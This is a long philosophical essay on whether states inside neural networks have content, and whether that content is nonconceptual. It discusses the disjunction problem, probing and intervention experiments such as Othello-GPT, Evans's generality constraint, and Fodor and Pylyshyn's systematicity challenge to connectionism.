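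This is a good case against symbols with assigned meanings that match things in the world one to one, but defenders of content in networks seldom claim that networks contain such symbols. A representation also doesn't have to preserve everything about its object. A photograph of the front of a house represents the house, even though nobody could rebuild the house from it. Whether a vector can stand for something without anyone assigning it a meaning depends on what determines content.

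### What could fix a state's content

Informational theories begin with reliable connections. Two recent accounts of representation in language models, Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, and Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, both measure such connections by mutual information:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

*H*(*X*) is the average uncertainty about *X* in bits, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. Suppose an image network processes 100 small patches. Fifty contain the boundary of an object, ten contain the border of a shadow on a flat surface, and forty contain neither. One unit is active on exactly the sixty patches with a border. Knowing whether it is active reduces the uncertainty about object boundaries from 1 bit to 0.39, so the unit carries 0.61 bits about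 them. It carries 0.97 bits about the wider property of being *an object boundary or a shadow border*, which is the full uncertainty about that property.

If a unit represented whatever it carried most information about, this unit would represent the wider property, and its response to a shadow could not be an error. Any apparent error could be explained away by widening the property like this. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that it applies to claims about what large models represent. If a horse in bad light sets off the same activation as a dog, something has to make the state represent dogs rather than dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Hutto and Myin are right that covariation alone cannot do this.

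Teleological theories add a function. Toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured toads with these states because they caught more flies. On Ruth Millikan's version, a state's content depends on the part of the system that uses it. The toad's tongue strikes when the state occurs, and the strike succeeds only if there is food in front of the toad, so the state is accurate when food is there. A heartbeat also has a function, but it has no accuracy condition because nothing in the body uses it as a guide to how things are elsewhere. Hutto and Myin can still insist that a condition for success is not a condition for truth. But the theory supplies a standard that a particular state can fail to meet, and it is hard to see what more a subpersonal accuracy condition would need.

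Networks did not evolve, but Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training plays the role of selection, because weights that reduce error tend to persist. They think it is irrelevant that mutations are random and changes in training are not, since selection and training both establish a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Shea likewise counts learning as a source of functions. For internal states to have content, he requires that they stand in relations to the world that the system can exploit, and that they interact in processes that serve a task.

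Tying content to history has an odd consequence, which philosophers illustrate with Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person created by accident in a lightning strike. Landau and Keren explain that, on Shea's account, Swampman's states have no settled content until he begins to learn from feedback. The same would be true of a network whose randomly generated weights happened to match a trained network's, even though it would classify pictures equally well.

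A further difficulty is that training scores only a network's output, not its hidden states. Backpropagation assigns each hidden unit a share of the error, which partly answers Smolensky's worry about tracing failures, but that share only indicates how to improve the output. Training may adjust a unit that tracked its property perfectly because later units used its signal badly.

Structural theories explain content by how relations among a system's states mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Artiga (2024) explains that the notion of structural representation is meant to answer sceptics by picking out processes that are hard to explain without representations. One candidate in language models comes from work cited by Goldstein and Levinstein, in which researchers recovered the rough geography of the world from a text-only model's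 activations for place names. But a resemblance explains nothing the system does unless the system uses it. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, therefore requires operations that exploit the relations between vehicles, the states that carry content. Attention heads, the components of a language model that compare the vectors for different pieces of text, perform operations of this kind. Even then, several different domains can share a structure, so a structural theory must also appeal to information or function to settle which one a state is about.

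### An edge detector and a shadow

The unit that is active at object boundaries is also active at shadow borders. Whether its response to a shadow is wrong does not depend on how common shadows are. A smoke alarm that goes off mostly for burnt toast is usually wrong when it sounds, and a thermometer may be right the first time it shows 45 degrees.

Suppose the network guides a robot that clears tables, and that it learned from photographs in which people had traced the outlines of objects. Training counted any outline around a shadow as an error. One day a lamp casts a sharp shadow across the table. The unit becomes active, the later layers respond as they would to the edge of a plate, and the gripper closes on nothing. The unit's response is wrong because, during training, the later layers' reliance on it reduced error when an object boundary was present, and now there isn't one. If people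 had instead trained the network to mark every sharp change in brightness, the same activity in response to the same picture would have been correct.

A unit's content depends on the later layers as much as on the training target. Brightness drops at the border of a shadow, but the colour of the table often stays nearly the same. If the later layers have learned to combine this unit with others that respond to colour, and to draw an outline only where both change, then this unit only has to respond to changes in brightness, and its response to the shadow is accurate. If the network outlines the shadow anyway, the mistake occurs later in the network. Two units can therefore respond to the same patches and still differ in content because the rest of the network uses them differently.

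The case is harder if every training photograph was evenly lit, with no shadows. Harding notes that philosophers disagree about errors that come from a change in the environment. Some count them as misrepresentation, but followers of Karen Neander usually do not. She holds that the toad's state represents small, dark, moving things, so the state is accurate about a pellet that an experimenter flicks past, even though the toad gains nothing by eating it. By the same reasoning, the unit represents changes in brightness and is accurate about the shadow. But object boundaries and changes in brightness always occurred together in this network's training, so its training history does not determine which of them the unit represents. Unless the later layers settle this, the content seems to be indeterminate between the two, and there is no fact about whether the unit misrepresented the shadow.

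### Probing and intervention

Harding turns these ideas into tests that researchers can carry out, at least approximately. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and a particular activation vector could misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition.

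To test whether an activation vector carries information about a property, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts the property from the vector. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the vector carries that information. But the network may not use it, so *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing alone as giving only an upper bound on what a model could use.

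To test whether a model uses a property, researchers alter the vector so that probes can no longer read the property from it, and leave everything else unchanged. They then check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing the information about singular and plural brings both to 50%, the model was probably using it. If the model switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, the intervention has disturbed something else.

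The test for misrepresentation starts with a case the model gets wrong. In Harding's made-up example, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activation until probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the result supports the researcher's suspicion. For the table-clearing robot, the researcher would shift the activation until probes indicate no boundary, keep the information about brightness and colour, and check whether the false outline disappears.

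In practice, nobody can hold everything else constant, because one vector carries information about many properties. Harding suggests controlling for the properties that appear in rival explanations and comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) delete the directions that a probe relies on and, as a complementary check, delete all the others to test how well the model performs with what remains. They also warn that pitfalls in the method have obscured how well such interventions work.

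The best-known application is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the board or the rules. Probes of its activations could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this alone proves little, because the activations might have held only a record of the moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from that record. But Li and colleagues also edited the activations to change the state of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Yetman stresses that when Li and colleagues trained the model on data with a quarter of the game tree missing, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, which a memorised table of moves and replies could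 not explain. Later researchers found that the model gets from board to move partly through a patchwork of narrow rules, but these rules still take the board as input.

Ramsey could object that his firing pin could pass these tests too. Suppose the gun's task is to fire if and only if someone pulls the trigger. The pin's position carries information about the trigger, and without the pin the gun doesn't fire. If a knock drives the pin forward, moving it back in time would prevent a wrong shot. But the pin has only one use. Yetman requires that a representation enable robust behaviour, which continues when conditions change, and argues that positing representations is justified because it unifies explanations. A squirrel may reach a bird feeder by many routes, and the claim that it represents where the feeder is covers them all, whereas we would need a new description of its muscles and nerves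 for each route. Othello-GPT's board states likewise affect moves all over the board and combine with one another. They differ from the pin only in degree, and Goldstein and Levinstein concede that a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of their conditions to some extent.

Yetman leaves out the requirement that misrepresentation be possible, on the grounds that inaccuracy need not lead to failure. A map of Toronto that is right only about the highways will still serve a driver who keeps to them. That is true, but the example works only because the map has accuracy conditions that most of it fails to meet. It shows that error can be hard to detect from behaviour, which is more a problem for Harding's test than for the requirement behind it.

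### From a model's words to its features

Much of the debate in 2025 and 2026 has been about language models as conversational agents. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two arguments that such systems have no mental states. One is based on failures at simple tasks, such as counting the *r*'s in "strawberry", and the other on how the models came about. They reply to the first that the model may receive the word as the chunks "str", "aw" and "berry", so that the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. They find neither argument decisive and defend a modest view on which people have some defeasible reason to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system that converses as if it had them. This reasoning does not extend to internal features, such as directions in a model's activation space, because they do not converse.

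A sentence that a language model prints can be false because English speakers have given it a meaning. Activation vectors cannot get meaning this way, because no community of speakers uses them. But they could still have content, even if the model's outputs are not about the world. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that a language model does not directly represent the world but a class of appropriate linguistic productions that its makers have constructed. Even if that is true of the model as a whole, one of its internal states could still misrepresent a singular subject as plural.

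The case for content is easiest to make for grammatical features, since they are properties of the text the model receives. Features for dogs or cities face the objection that a text-only model has never encountered a dog or a city. Goldstein and Levinstein, who are concerned with activations rather than output, answer that dogs cause people to write about dogs, and that this writing shapes the activations. They add that a representation need not be caused by what it represents. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, although the storm does not cause the reading. They conclude that the evidence for internal representations in language models is strong, but leave open whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would require. Yetman also defends internal representations, but stays neutral on whether they concern only text or the world beyond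 it.

Some researchers think that comparing networks could close this gap. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), the activation spaces of models become more alike as the models get larger, even between models of text and models of images, because they all approximate one underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that the comparisons measure only how similarly two networks arrange their inputs. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues in which many of the similarities disappeared once the researchers corrected for chance resemblances, which become more common as models grow. Even a perfect match would not solve the disjunction problem. If two networks arranged their states for dogs, wolves and cats in the same way, that would not settle whether either network's state represents dogs, pictures of dogs or the word "dog".

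## Whose concepts matter, and does having none count?

Suppose a unit in an image classifier can misrepresent an edge, and so has content. The definition of nonconceptual content mentions a subject, and the philosophers who framed it were thinking of people and animals. It is less clear what the subject is when the state belongs to a network. If the subject is the classifier, it presumably has no concept of an edge, which suggests that the content is nonconceptual. But a subject with no concepts at all may not meet the definition in an interesting way.

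### Finding the subject

A classifier that sorts photographs of crockery into cups, plates and bowls might have a hidden unit that represents an edge at a certain place. The subject whose concepts matter might be the unit, the whole classifier, or a larger system that contains the classifier, such as a robot that clears tables.

The concepts that matter are those of the system that has the beliefs, if anything does, rather than those of a single unit. A unit has no concepts, just as a single neuron in a professor's brain has none. If the concepts that mattered were those of whatever part carries the content, the professor's belief that cheese is nutritious would also have nonconceptual content, since none of the neurons that carry it has the concept *cheese*. All content would then be nonconceptual, and the term would distinguish nothing. In a passage that Bermúdez and Macpherson quote, Evans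 likewise distinguishes the case in which "the person, rather than some part of his brain" receives information.

On Crane's definition, a state is nonconceptual if something can be in it without having the concept. So if the classifier could be in the same state outside the robot, the state is nonconceptual inside the robot too. This holds even if the robot has the concept *edge* and the classifier lacks it, which could happen if the robot's planning program can reason about the edges of tables.

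For a language model, the concepts that matter could also be those of the character in whose voice it writes. A model might write as a physicist in one conversation and as a four-year-old in the next, and the four-year-old will seem not to have the concept *proton*. For internal states, the network's concepts are the better choice, because the same weights produce both characters and a feature can be active while the model writes as either.

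### Contents that their owners cannot grasp

Cognitive scientists were ascribing contents to parts of people well before image classifiers became a concern. The usual example is Marr's zero-crossings, which most perceivers have no concept of. Suppose the brightness along one row of an image is 10, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20. The differences between neighbours are 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, and the differences between those are 2, 4, −4, −2. This last series passes through zero between 4 and −4, where the brightness changes fastest, so a zero-crossing is a good sign of an edge.

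In a 1978 paper, Stephen Stich called states like those that register zero-crossings "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief. They differ from beliefs in that people are not conscious of them and they do not combine with beliefs in inference. To adapt an example of Stich's, a linguist might believe that if English has a certain rule, then Chomsky is mistaken. She would conclude that Chomsky is mistaken if she came to believe that English has the rule, but not if her brain merely used the rule to understand speech.

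These states are candidates for nonconceptual content because they are isolated from inference, not because they are unconscious. Someone can believe for years that the earth goes round the sun without consciously thinking of it, and the belief still requires the concepts *earth* and *sun*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a concept gets its identity partly from its place in a web of beliefs, so a state isolated from that web is hard to regard as built from concepts.

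The unit in the crockery classifier does much the same job as a state that registers zero-crossings. But the linguist has many beliefs from which her subdoxastic states are isolated, while the classifier seems to have no beliefs at all. The human cases are good evidence that a system can contain contents its owner cannot grasp, but it is a further claim that this is possible when the owner cannot grasp anything.

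### The threat of triviality

If we take that further step, the question about networks becomes suspiciously easy to answer. Let *S* be a state with content, and let *K* be the concepts needed to specify that content.

1. *S* is nonconceptual if it is possible to be in *S* without having *K*.
2. A certain network is in *S* and has no concepts, so it doesn't have *K*.
3. Therefore *S* is nonconceptual.

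The argument works equally well whatever *S* is like, whether it is an edge detector, a feature that tracks sarcasm, or a state that somehow represented the whole proof of Pythagoras's theorem. If people can be in the same state as the network, the argument establishes that the state is nonconceptual even in them.

One reply is to accept the result, since psychologists reason about infants in this way and few people find their conclusions empty. But Baillargeon's experiment with the screen was surprising because it gave evidence that infants represent a hidden object at all. Given that evidence, and a standard for concepts that infants fail, it follows immediately that the representation is nonconceptual. With networks, too, we would have to show that a state has content and that the network has no concepts. Calling the state "nonconceptual" would then be correct, but we would learn nothing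 more about it.

The term "nonconceptual" usually marks a contrast between experience and belief. When a woman sees the difference between two color chips, red-27 and red-29, the contrast is between her experience and what she can believe about the chips. A network with no concepts has no beliefs to contrast with its representations, so the term would lose its usual point if applied to it.

Some reformulations make the definition even easier to satisfy. Sanhueza Rodríguez (2021), in *Nonconceptualism and content independence*, suggests that a perceptual experience is nonconceptual if having it doesn't require any particular concept. This definition doesn't mention content, so philosophers who deny that perception represents anything can accept it too. It applies only to experiences, which excludes thermostats, but without that restriction every state of a thermostat would qualify.

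In *Nonconceptual Content*, Schmidt makes a more helpful change by classifying states according to whether a subject must *exercise* the relevant concepts to be in them, regardless of whether the subject possesses those concepts. This doesn't help with a network that has no concepts, since it can't exercise any. But suppose a language model has the concept *noun*, because it can explain what nouns are and correct other people's mistakes about them. It may also have a hidden state that marks each noun in a soup recipe. To apply Schmidt's criterion, researchers would have to investigate whether that state draws on the same ability as the model's explanations of grammar. It might not, even though the model has the concept.

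### Two claims about one hidden unit

Another way to make the question harder is to ask about the content itself. Heck (2000), in *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, separated the state view, which concerns what it takes to be in a state, from the content view, which concerns what the content is made of. Evans and his followers had tended to run the two together. The paint chips support the state view alone. For all they show, a novice's experience of red-27 might have exactly the content of a colour expert's belief, and the novice might simply be able to have that content in view without the concept. (Alex Byrne later used this gap against Michael Tye, whose theory of experience requires nonconceptual content.)

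Because the claims are distinct, one can accept both, neither, or just one. Thomas Crowther made this point in *Two conceptions of conceptualism and nonconceptualism* (2006), and an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article lists the four combinations. The table applies these combinations to the unit that is active at edges, in a classifier that lacks the concept *edge*.

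| Position | Does the state require the concept *edge*? | Is *edge* part of the content? | Consequence for the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and content both conceptual | Yes | Yes | The unit cannot represent an edge |
| State conceptual, content nonconceptual | Yes | No | The unit cannot represent an edge |
| State nonconceptual, content conceptual | No | Yes | The unit represents just what a person believes who believes that there is an edge there |
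| State and content both nonconceptual | No | No | The unit represents an edge, but in some other way than a belief does |

If the unit represents an edge, the first two positions are wrong about this case. Their defenders could reply that the classifier has the concept of an edge, since, on the loosest standard, having a concept only means being able to tell one sort of thing from others. But the classifier as a whole only sorts crockery. One of its parts responds selectively to edges, and the classifier can do nothing else with them.

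On the state view, therefore, the unit's state is nonconceptual. Choosing between the last two rows takes more argument. In *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck argues that such a choice is more than a matter of which abstract objects theorists find convenient for describing contents. Heck imagines a theorist who labels each belief with a different ordinal number (first, second, third and so on). The labels distinguish the beliefs but obscure how they are related. Someone who believes that *a* is F, and that all Fs are G, will tend to believe that *a* is G. This tendency makes sense if the contents have parts in common, but it can't be read off labels such as 17th, 40th and 212th. Heck concludes that a state has conceptual content only if such parts help to explain how it interacts with other states.

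The mental maps people use to find their way around do not meet this standard. Nobody can form a map that is the negation of a map of Boston, or one that puts the station either here or there. Moving one marker on a map changes its relation to many others at once, whereas a belief about where the station is can change while most neighbouring beliefs stay the same. Heck therefore thinks the content of a map is a spatial arrangement, which no particular list of propositions captures.

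A layer of edge detectors looks more like a map than a list of beliefs. Each unit covers one place, and together their activities represent an arrangement of edges. The comparison isn't perfect, because many image networks also contain units that respond to an edge at any of several neighbouring places, which is at least a rudimentary way of representing "here or there". Whether the parts of such states combine freely enough to count as concepts is an empirical question. The triviality argument therefore doesn't defeat the content view, because on that view the answer depends on how the layer is organised and not just on which concepts the classifier lacks.

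### Whether the two views can be kept apart

José Luis Bermúdez and Josefa Toribio have argued that the state view cannot be held independently of a view about content. If they are right, the easy verdict on whether a network's state is nonconceptual also settles the harder question of whether its content is.

Bermúdez starts from the condition that any content we ascribe to a subject must capture how things appear to her. If perception and belief shared one kind of content, and it consisted of concepts, a perceiver who lacked those concepts would be representing the world in a way that is not available to her. He also asks why beliefs should require concepts when perceptions do not. A difference in their content would explain this, but a philosopher who holds only the state view cannot give that explanation. He thinks that appealing to their different functional roles doesn't answer the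 question, because it leaves unexplained why one role requires concepts and the other doesn't.

Toribio relies on a similar condition when she argues that a creature without concepts cannot have states with conceptual content. *Relativizing the Opposition between Content and State Nonconceptualism* (de Sá Pereira 2015) illustrates the condition with Tybalt, who believes that Romeo loves Juliet but not that Montague's son does, because he doesn't know that Romeo is Montague's son. If the content of a belief were just the people and relations it concerns, believing either would have the same content, and we could not explain how Tybalt could believe one and not the other. The content must therefore include his way of thinking of Romeo.

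Laura Duhau replies for the state view that the difference may lie in the representations and not in what they represent. Tybalt could have two mental names for one man. De Sá Pereira does not think this is enough, but he also denies that an experience has one true content. On his account, theorists classify states in different ways for different purposes. They need a fine-grained content to explain why someone fails to recognise a thing, and a coarser, shared one to explain how two creatures can attend to the same thing from different positions. This is a sensible approach to networks too. A researcher comparing edge detectors in two classifiers wants a content they have in common, while one investigating why only the first is fooled by a certain drawing wants a finer description.

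Bermúdez's question about functional role has a better answer than he allows. *The Psychofunctionalist Argument Against Nonconceptualism* combines the theory that a mental state is defined by its typical causes and effects with a hypothesis from neuroscience that conscious vision mainly produces judgments, while a separate, unconscious system guides the hand. For example, one patient with brain damage could not report the sizes of objects but still opened her fingers by the right amount to pick them up. If consciously seeing a red triangle typically causes the belief that one is there, then only something capable of that belief can have the experience, and the belief requires concepts. The experience would then require concepts because of what it causes, whatever kind of content it has. The hypothesis about vision is open to dispute, but the argument shows how a functional role can make a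 state require concepts. The unit in the classifier has no such role, because the classifier forms no beliefs.

The condition about appearances is also difficult to apply here, since presumably nothing appears to the classifier in any way. Toribio's second argument, in *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, does not depend on this condition. She considers the complaint that nonconceptualists mistake properties of states for properties of contents, and replies that the complaint can itself be a mistake. If we ascribe contents to explain behaviour, then a state's structure bears on what kind of content it has, because that structure helps explain the behaviour. This argument does extend to networks, whose structure researchers can examine. But it supports a conclusion about a network's content only when someone has examined that structure, not merely because the network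 has no concepts.

### Must a subject have some concepts?

The triviality argument assumes that something with no concepts can be in a state with content. Christopher Peacocke called this assumption the autonomy thesis and argued against it in 1992. His argument concerns spatial content and runs roughly as follows. A creature represents the space around it only if it has some grasp of that space as objective. To have this grasp, it must be able to build up a picture of its surroundings, revise the picture as it moves, and recognise places when it returns to them. It must therefore represent its own changing position as well as the layout. Peacocke thought this requires at least a primitive concept of itself, of the sort that adults express with "I". A creature with no concepts would therefore have no states with spatial content.

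Bermúdez accepted most of these steps but rejected the last. He argued that a creature can register its own position without any concept of itself, because perception already carries information about the perceiver. As an animal walks, the pattern of light at its eyes shifts with its movement. In a 1973 experiment by J. R. Lishman and D. N. Lee, people stood in a room whose walls moved while the floor stayed still, and they adjusted their posture to correct for a movement they were not making. Infants and many animals have access to this kind of information. Peacocke was unconvinced at first, but by 2002 he had accepted the autonomy thesis. He agreed that abilities such as registering one's own position do not depend on a concept of oneself, and added that they need not involve any first-person notion at all.

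On Peacocke's original view, the unit in a classifier without concepts could not represent an edge at a place, and the triviality argument would fail at its second step. Bermúdez's reply removes this obstacle but keeps the other requirements, and an ordinary image classifier doesn't meet them. It processes each photograph separately, has no position of its own, and never returns to a place. Chrisley's navigational network comes somewhat closer to meeting them, since it updates a code for its location with every move. Peacocke's later view requires slightly less than Bermúdez's, but it still requires the ability to keep track of a layout, which the classifier lacks.

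This doesn't prove that the unit has no content. Peacocke and Bermúdez were discussing what a whole creature perceives, and a state that registers a zero-crossing doesn't keep track of a layout either. More likely, such a unit represents a place in the photograph rather than in the room where it was taken. The argument also doesn't apply to content that isn't spatial, such as a language model's representation of a subject as plural.

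Bermúdez and Macpherson have a further argument for autonomy. They hold that only creatures with language have concepts, but that we have to explain much of what animals do by how they represent the world. It follows that some creatures represent the world without concepts. The argument depends on its second premise, and Ramsey disputes the corresponding premise for an image classifier, since he thinks causes and effects explain what hidden units do.

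Sanhueza Rodríguez points out that the autonomy thesis differs from the state view. Even if every perceiver must have some concepts, a perceiver may still lack the concept of a particular shade. Someone who rejects the autonomy thesis can therefore still say that people see red-27 nonconceptually, and can say the same of a network that has other concepts but lacks that one. Rejecting the thesis rules out nonconceptual content only for networks that have no concepts at all.

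### If all content is nonconceptual, or all of it conceptual

Stalnaker holds that every content is a set of possible worlds and that none has concepts as parts, which makes the question trivial in a different way. On his view, the belief that there is an edge at a certain place has the same content as the activity of a unit that represents an edge there. This fits well with measures of information, which also describe a state by the possibilities it rules out. But it does not follow that every state is nonconceptual on the state view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content* points out. Stalnaker can still say that beliefs require concepts and that perceptions, or the states of hidden units, do not.

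But Stalnaker has to ignore some differences that matter to explanation. In plane geometry, a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles. One network could detect such triangles by comparing sides and another by comparing angles. On Stalnaker's view, their states would have the same content, although one network might misclassify a drawing with a slightly bent side when the other would not. He could attribute the difference to the vehicles, as Duhau does with Tybalt's two names.

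McDowell takes the opposite view, arguing in *Mind and World* (1994) that an experience can be rationally related to a belief only if the experience has conceptual content. When a woman believes that a cup is yellow because of how it looks, for example, its look is her reason for the belief and not merely the cause. Heck explains that this position is appealing because, if the woman sees that the cup is yellow, she need only adopt the content of what she sees to believe it.

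Heck agrees that experiences give reasons but denies that reasons have to be conceptual. If someone's mental map has a chemist's on a corner and she finds a bank there, it is rational for her to revise the map, though neither the old map nor the new one has conceptual content. Peacocke proposes that part of having the concept *square* is being ready to apply it to things that look a certain way, and things can look that way to someone who lacks the concept. The look then justifies the judgment that something is square because of what the concept is. Bill Brewer objects that this fails to explain how the subject herself recognises the look as a reason. Heck's map example is a good reason to doubt McDowell's general principle, but Brewer's objection has some force wherever a subject is supposed to know what her reasons are.

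None of this directly concerns the unit in the classifier, because the unit isn't anyone's reason for believing or doing anything. Heck notes that a philosopher who thinks perceptual experience is conceptual can allow nonconceptual content in subpersonal states. McDowell does not, but that is because he regards all subpersonal content as "as if" content. According to Schmidt, McDowell grants animals and infants without concepts a "perceptual sensitivity" that has no content, and he could presumably grant a classifier no more than that.

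His thesis bears more on a language model that takes images as input. Such a model might report that a plate is chipped and, when someone asks why it says so, mention a gap in the rim. If the model has beliefs, then on McDowell's view whatever gives it a reason to believe the plate is chipped must already represent the gap as a gap in the rim. Its early edge detectors would help cause the answer without giving the model a reason for it, as retinal cells do in a person. On Heck's view, an earlier, more map-like state could also be a reason, provided the model revises its beliefs in light of it.

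## Can network features be recombined as concepts can?

On Heck's account, a state has conceptual content only if it shares parts with other states and those parts help to explain how the states interact. Many network states clearly share elements. It is harder to tell whether these elements combine as freely as concepts do, and whether the way they combine affects what the network does next.

### Evans's generality constraint

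Under Evans's generality constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G she has a conception of, and that *b* is F, for every object *b* she can think about. So someone who can think that Anna is happy and that Bruno is tired can also think that Anna is tired. Evans exempted combinations that mix categories, such as the thought that the number seven is tired.

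Evans's reason for the generality constraint was that thinking Anna is happy exercises two abilities, the ability to think of Anna and the ability to think of someone's being happy. Being able to think of Anna means knowing what it would be for various things to be true of her, so an ability that worked in only one thought would not be an ability to think of her. Evans was making a claim about abilities and did not infer that the brain contains a symbol for Anna. A network could therefore satisfy the constraint without containing anything like words.

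The phrase "for every property" is very demanding. A quirk of memory or upbringing might prevent a person from ever combining two particular ideas, and it would be harsh to conclude that she lacks one of them. A weaker constraint would require only a reasonable range of combinations. Peter Carruthers has argued that even bees could have concepts, although they can combine them in only a few ways. Elisabeth Camp, by contrast, has questioned the exemption for mixed categories, since the thought that seven is tired may just be false. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) sorts readings of the constraint along three dimensions and argues that appeals to it run into difficulties unless they specify which reading they use.

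For networks, the weak reading is too easy to satisfy. A layer of edge detectors can represent a vertical edge on the left and a horizontal one on the right, or the reverse, and likewise for every other place and orientation it covers. But it may do this with a separate unit for each combination of place and orientation, in which case nothing in the layer corresponds to *vertical* as such. To rule out such cases, we have to look at what produces the combinations.

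### Systematicity and common causes

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn used a similar observation against connectionism. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This would be a strange coincidence if the two thoughts were unrelated items in the mind. They explained it with the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thoughts are structured like sentences and that mental processes respond to this structure. The two thoughts then contain the same symbols in different arrangements. They argued that a network, by contrast, could easily have a unit for one of these thoughts and none for the other. Someone could build a network that always had both, but the fact that it was a network would not explain why it had both.

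Connectionists therefore face a dilemma. Networks without symbol-like parts leave systematicity unexplained, and networks with such parts merely implement a language of thought. Some critics replied that thought isn't systematic, and others said they did not understand the claim. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) defends the challenge by spelling out what systematicity is, and maintains that any real alternative to the language of thought must explain it.

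Martin Davies reached a similar conclusion from our everyday view of ourselves as thinkers, in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*. He argues, roughly, that someone who has the concept *bachelor* will infer from the thought that Tom is a bachelor that Tom is unmarried, and will infer the same about Raj or anyone else, and that in a real thinker one mechanism is responsible for all of these inferences. Davies calls such a process causally systematic. But one mechanism can treat the thoughts about Tom and Raj alike only if they share a physical property it can respond to. That property would function as a word in a language of thought.

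In Smolensky's coffee example, the pattern for coffee changes with the container, so no single item recurs for a mechanism to respond to. Davies concludes that connectionism is, at least on the face of it, in tension with the everyday view of thinking. He also considers the alarming possibility that, if connectionism is true of us, we are not thinkers in the everyday sense.

Context dependence does not establish the lack of a common cause. Two patterns can differ in most respects and still share a direction in activation space, and one set of weights can respond to that direction wherever it occurs. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens in a given network. Davies's standard also groups a distributed network that lacks a common mechanism with a look-up table that has one row per bachelor, although the network, unlike the table, may make the right inference about a bachelor absent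 from its training data. Still, his argument shows that experiments should look for one mechanism at work across many combinations.

### How vectors can have parts

*Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024) describes two replies to the dilemma. One is that human thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed, so nobody should hold networks to a higher standard. The other is that networks can have structured representations without implementing a classical symbol system.

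Smolensky's later work took the second route. In his method, one vector stands for each person and another for each role, and the network combines them by multiplication. Let John be (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1), and let the role of lover be (2, 1) and that of beloved (1, −2). To put John in the role of lover, we multiply the role vector by each of John's numbers in turn, which gives (2, 1, 2, 1). Mary as beloved is (1, −2, −1, 2). The sums for the two thoughts are

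John loves Mary: (3, −1, 1, 3)

Mary loves John: (3, −1, −1, −3).

We find the lover by multiplying each half of the vector by (2, 1), entry by entry, then adding the products for each half and dividing by 5. The first vector gives (1, 1), which is John, and the second gives (1, −1), which is Mary. The same procedure works for any pair of people, so a network using this scheme will be systematic.

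Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that John's vector does not occur in (3, −1, 1, 3). Nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "John", but here John's vector can only be calculated from the whole, and they held that something merely calculable cannot cause anything. The objection is fair if nothing in the network performs the calculation. If later weights do perform it, the network's next step depends on who the lover is, and it is hard to see what the network still lacks. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, accepts that such models have a syntax and processes sensitive to it, and concludes that they are language-of-thought models of a new kind.

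Newer networks can learn to recombine without anyone designing a scheme for it. Millière cites a 2023 study in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a stream of small artificial languages, each with its own grammar. Suppose, as an invented example, that "mip" means a red dot, "gan" means a green dot and "mip tor" means three red dots. A learner who has never seen "gan tor" should answer with three green dots. In a controlled experiment with such tasks, the network was about as accurate as people and made similar errors, although it had no built-in rule for combining meanings. Other researchers found that continuing to train a network long after it has mastered its examples can make its computations more tree-like, as a grammar's are, and improve its performance on new sentences.

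Researchers have also found mechanisms for variable binding, the ability to assign an item (the "filler") to a role regardless of what the item is. Millière describes the binding in transformers as "fuzzy". The parts of the vector that hold the fillers don't always work like separate slots in a computer's memory, so roles and fillers are only partly independent. Millière concludes that these networks compute over representations with real parts, but that calling this a language of thought would make the language of thought hypothesis trivial.

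That dispute matters more for the theory of the mind than for what kind of content networks carry. If a network can combine the same elements in many different ways, and its later processing depends on which elements they are, it meets much of what Evans and Heck require, whether or not we call it a classical system. The evidence from performance is mixed, however. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns reveal something essential to what we mean by "concept".

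### Testing images of ovals and rectangles

Good performance on new combinations doesn't show whether the parts inside a network produce it. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) tested this more directly in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. They started from Fodor's (1998) five conditions for concepts: concepts are mental items that act as causes and effects, they apply to things in the world, they are constituents of thoughts and of one another, many of them are learned, and different people can share them. They left out learning, since few doubt that networks learn, and turned the other conditions into four tests.

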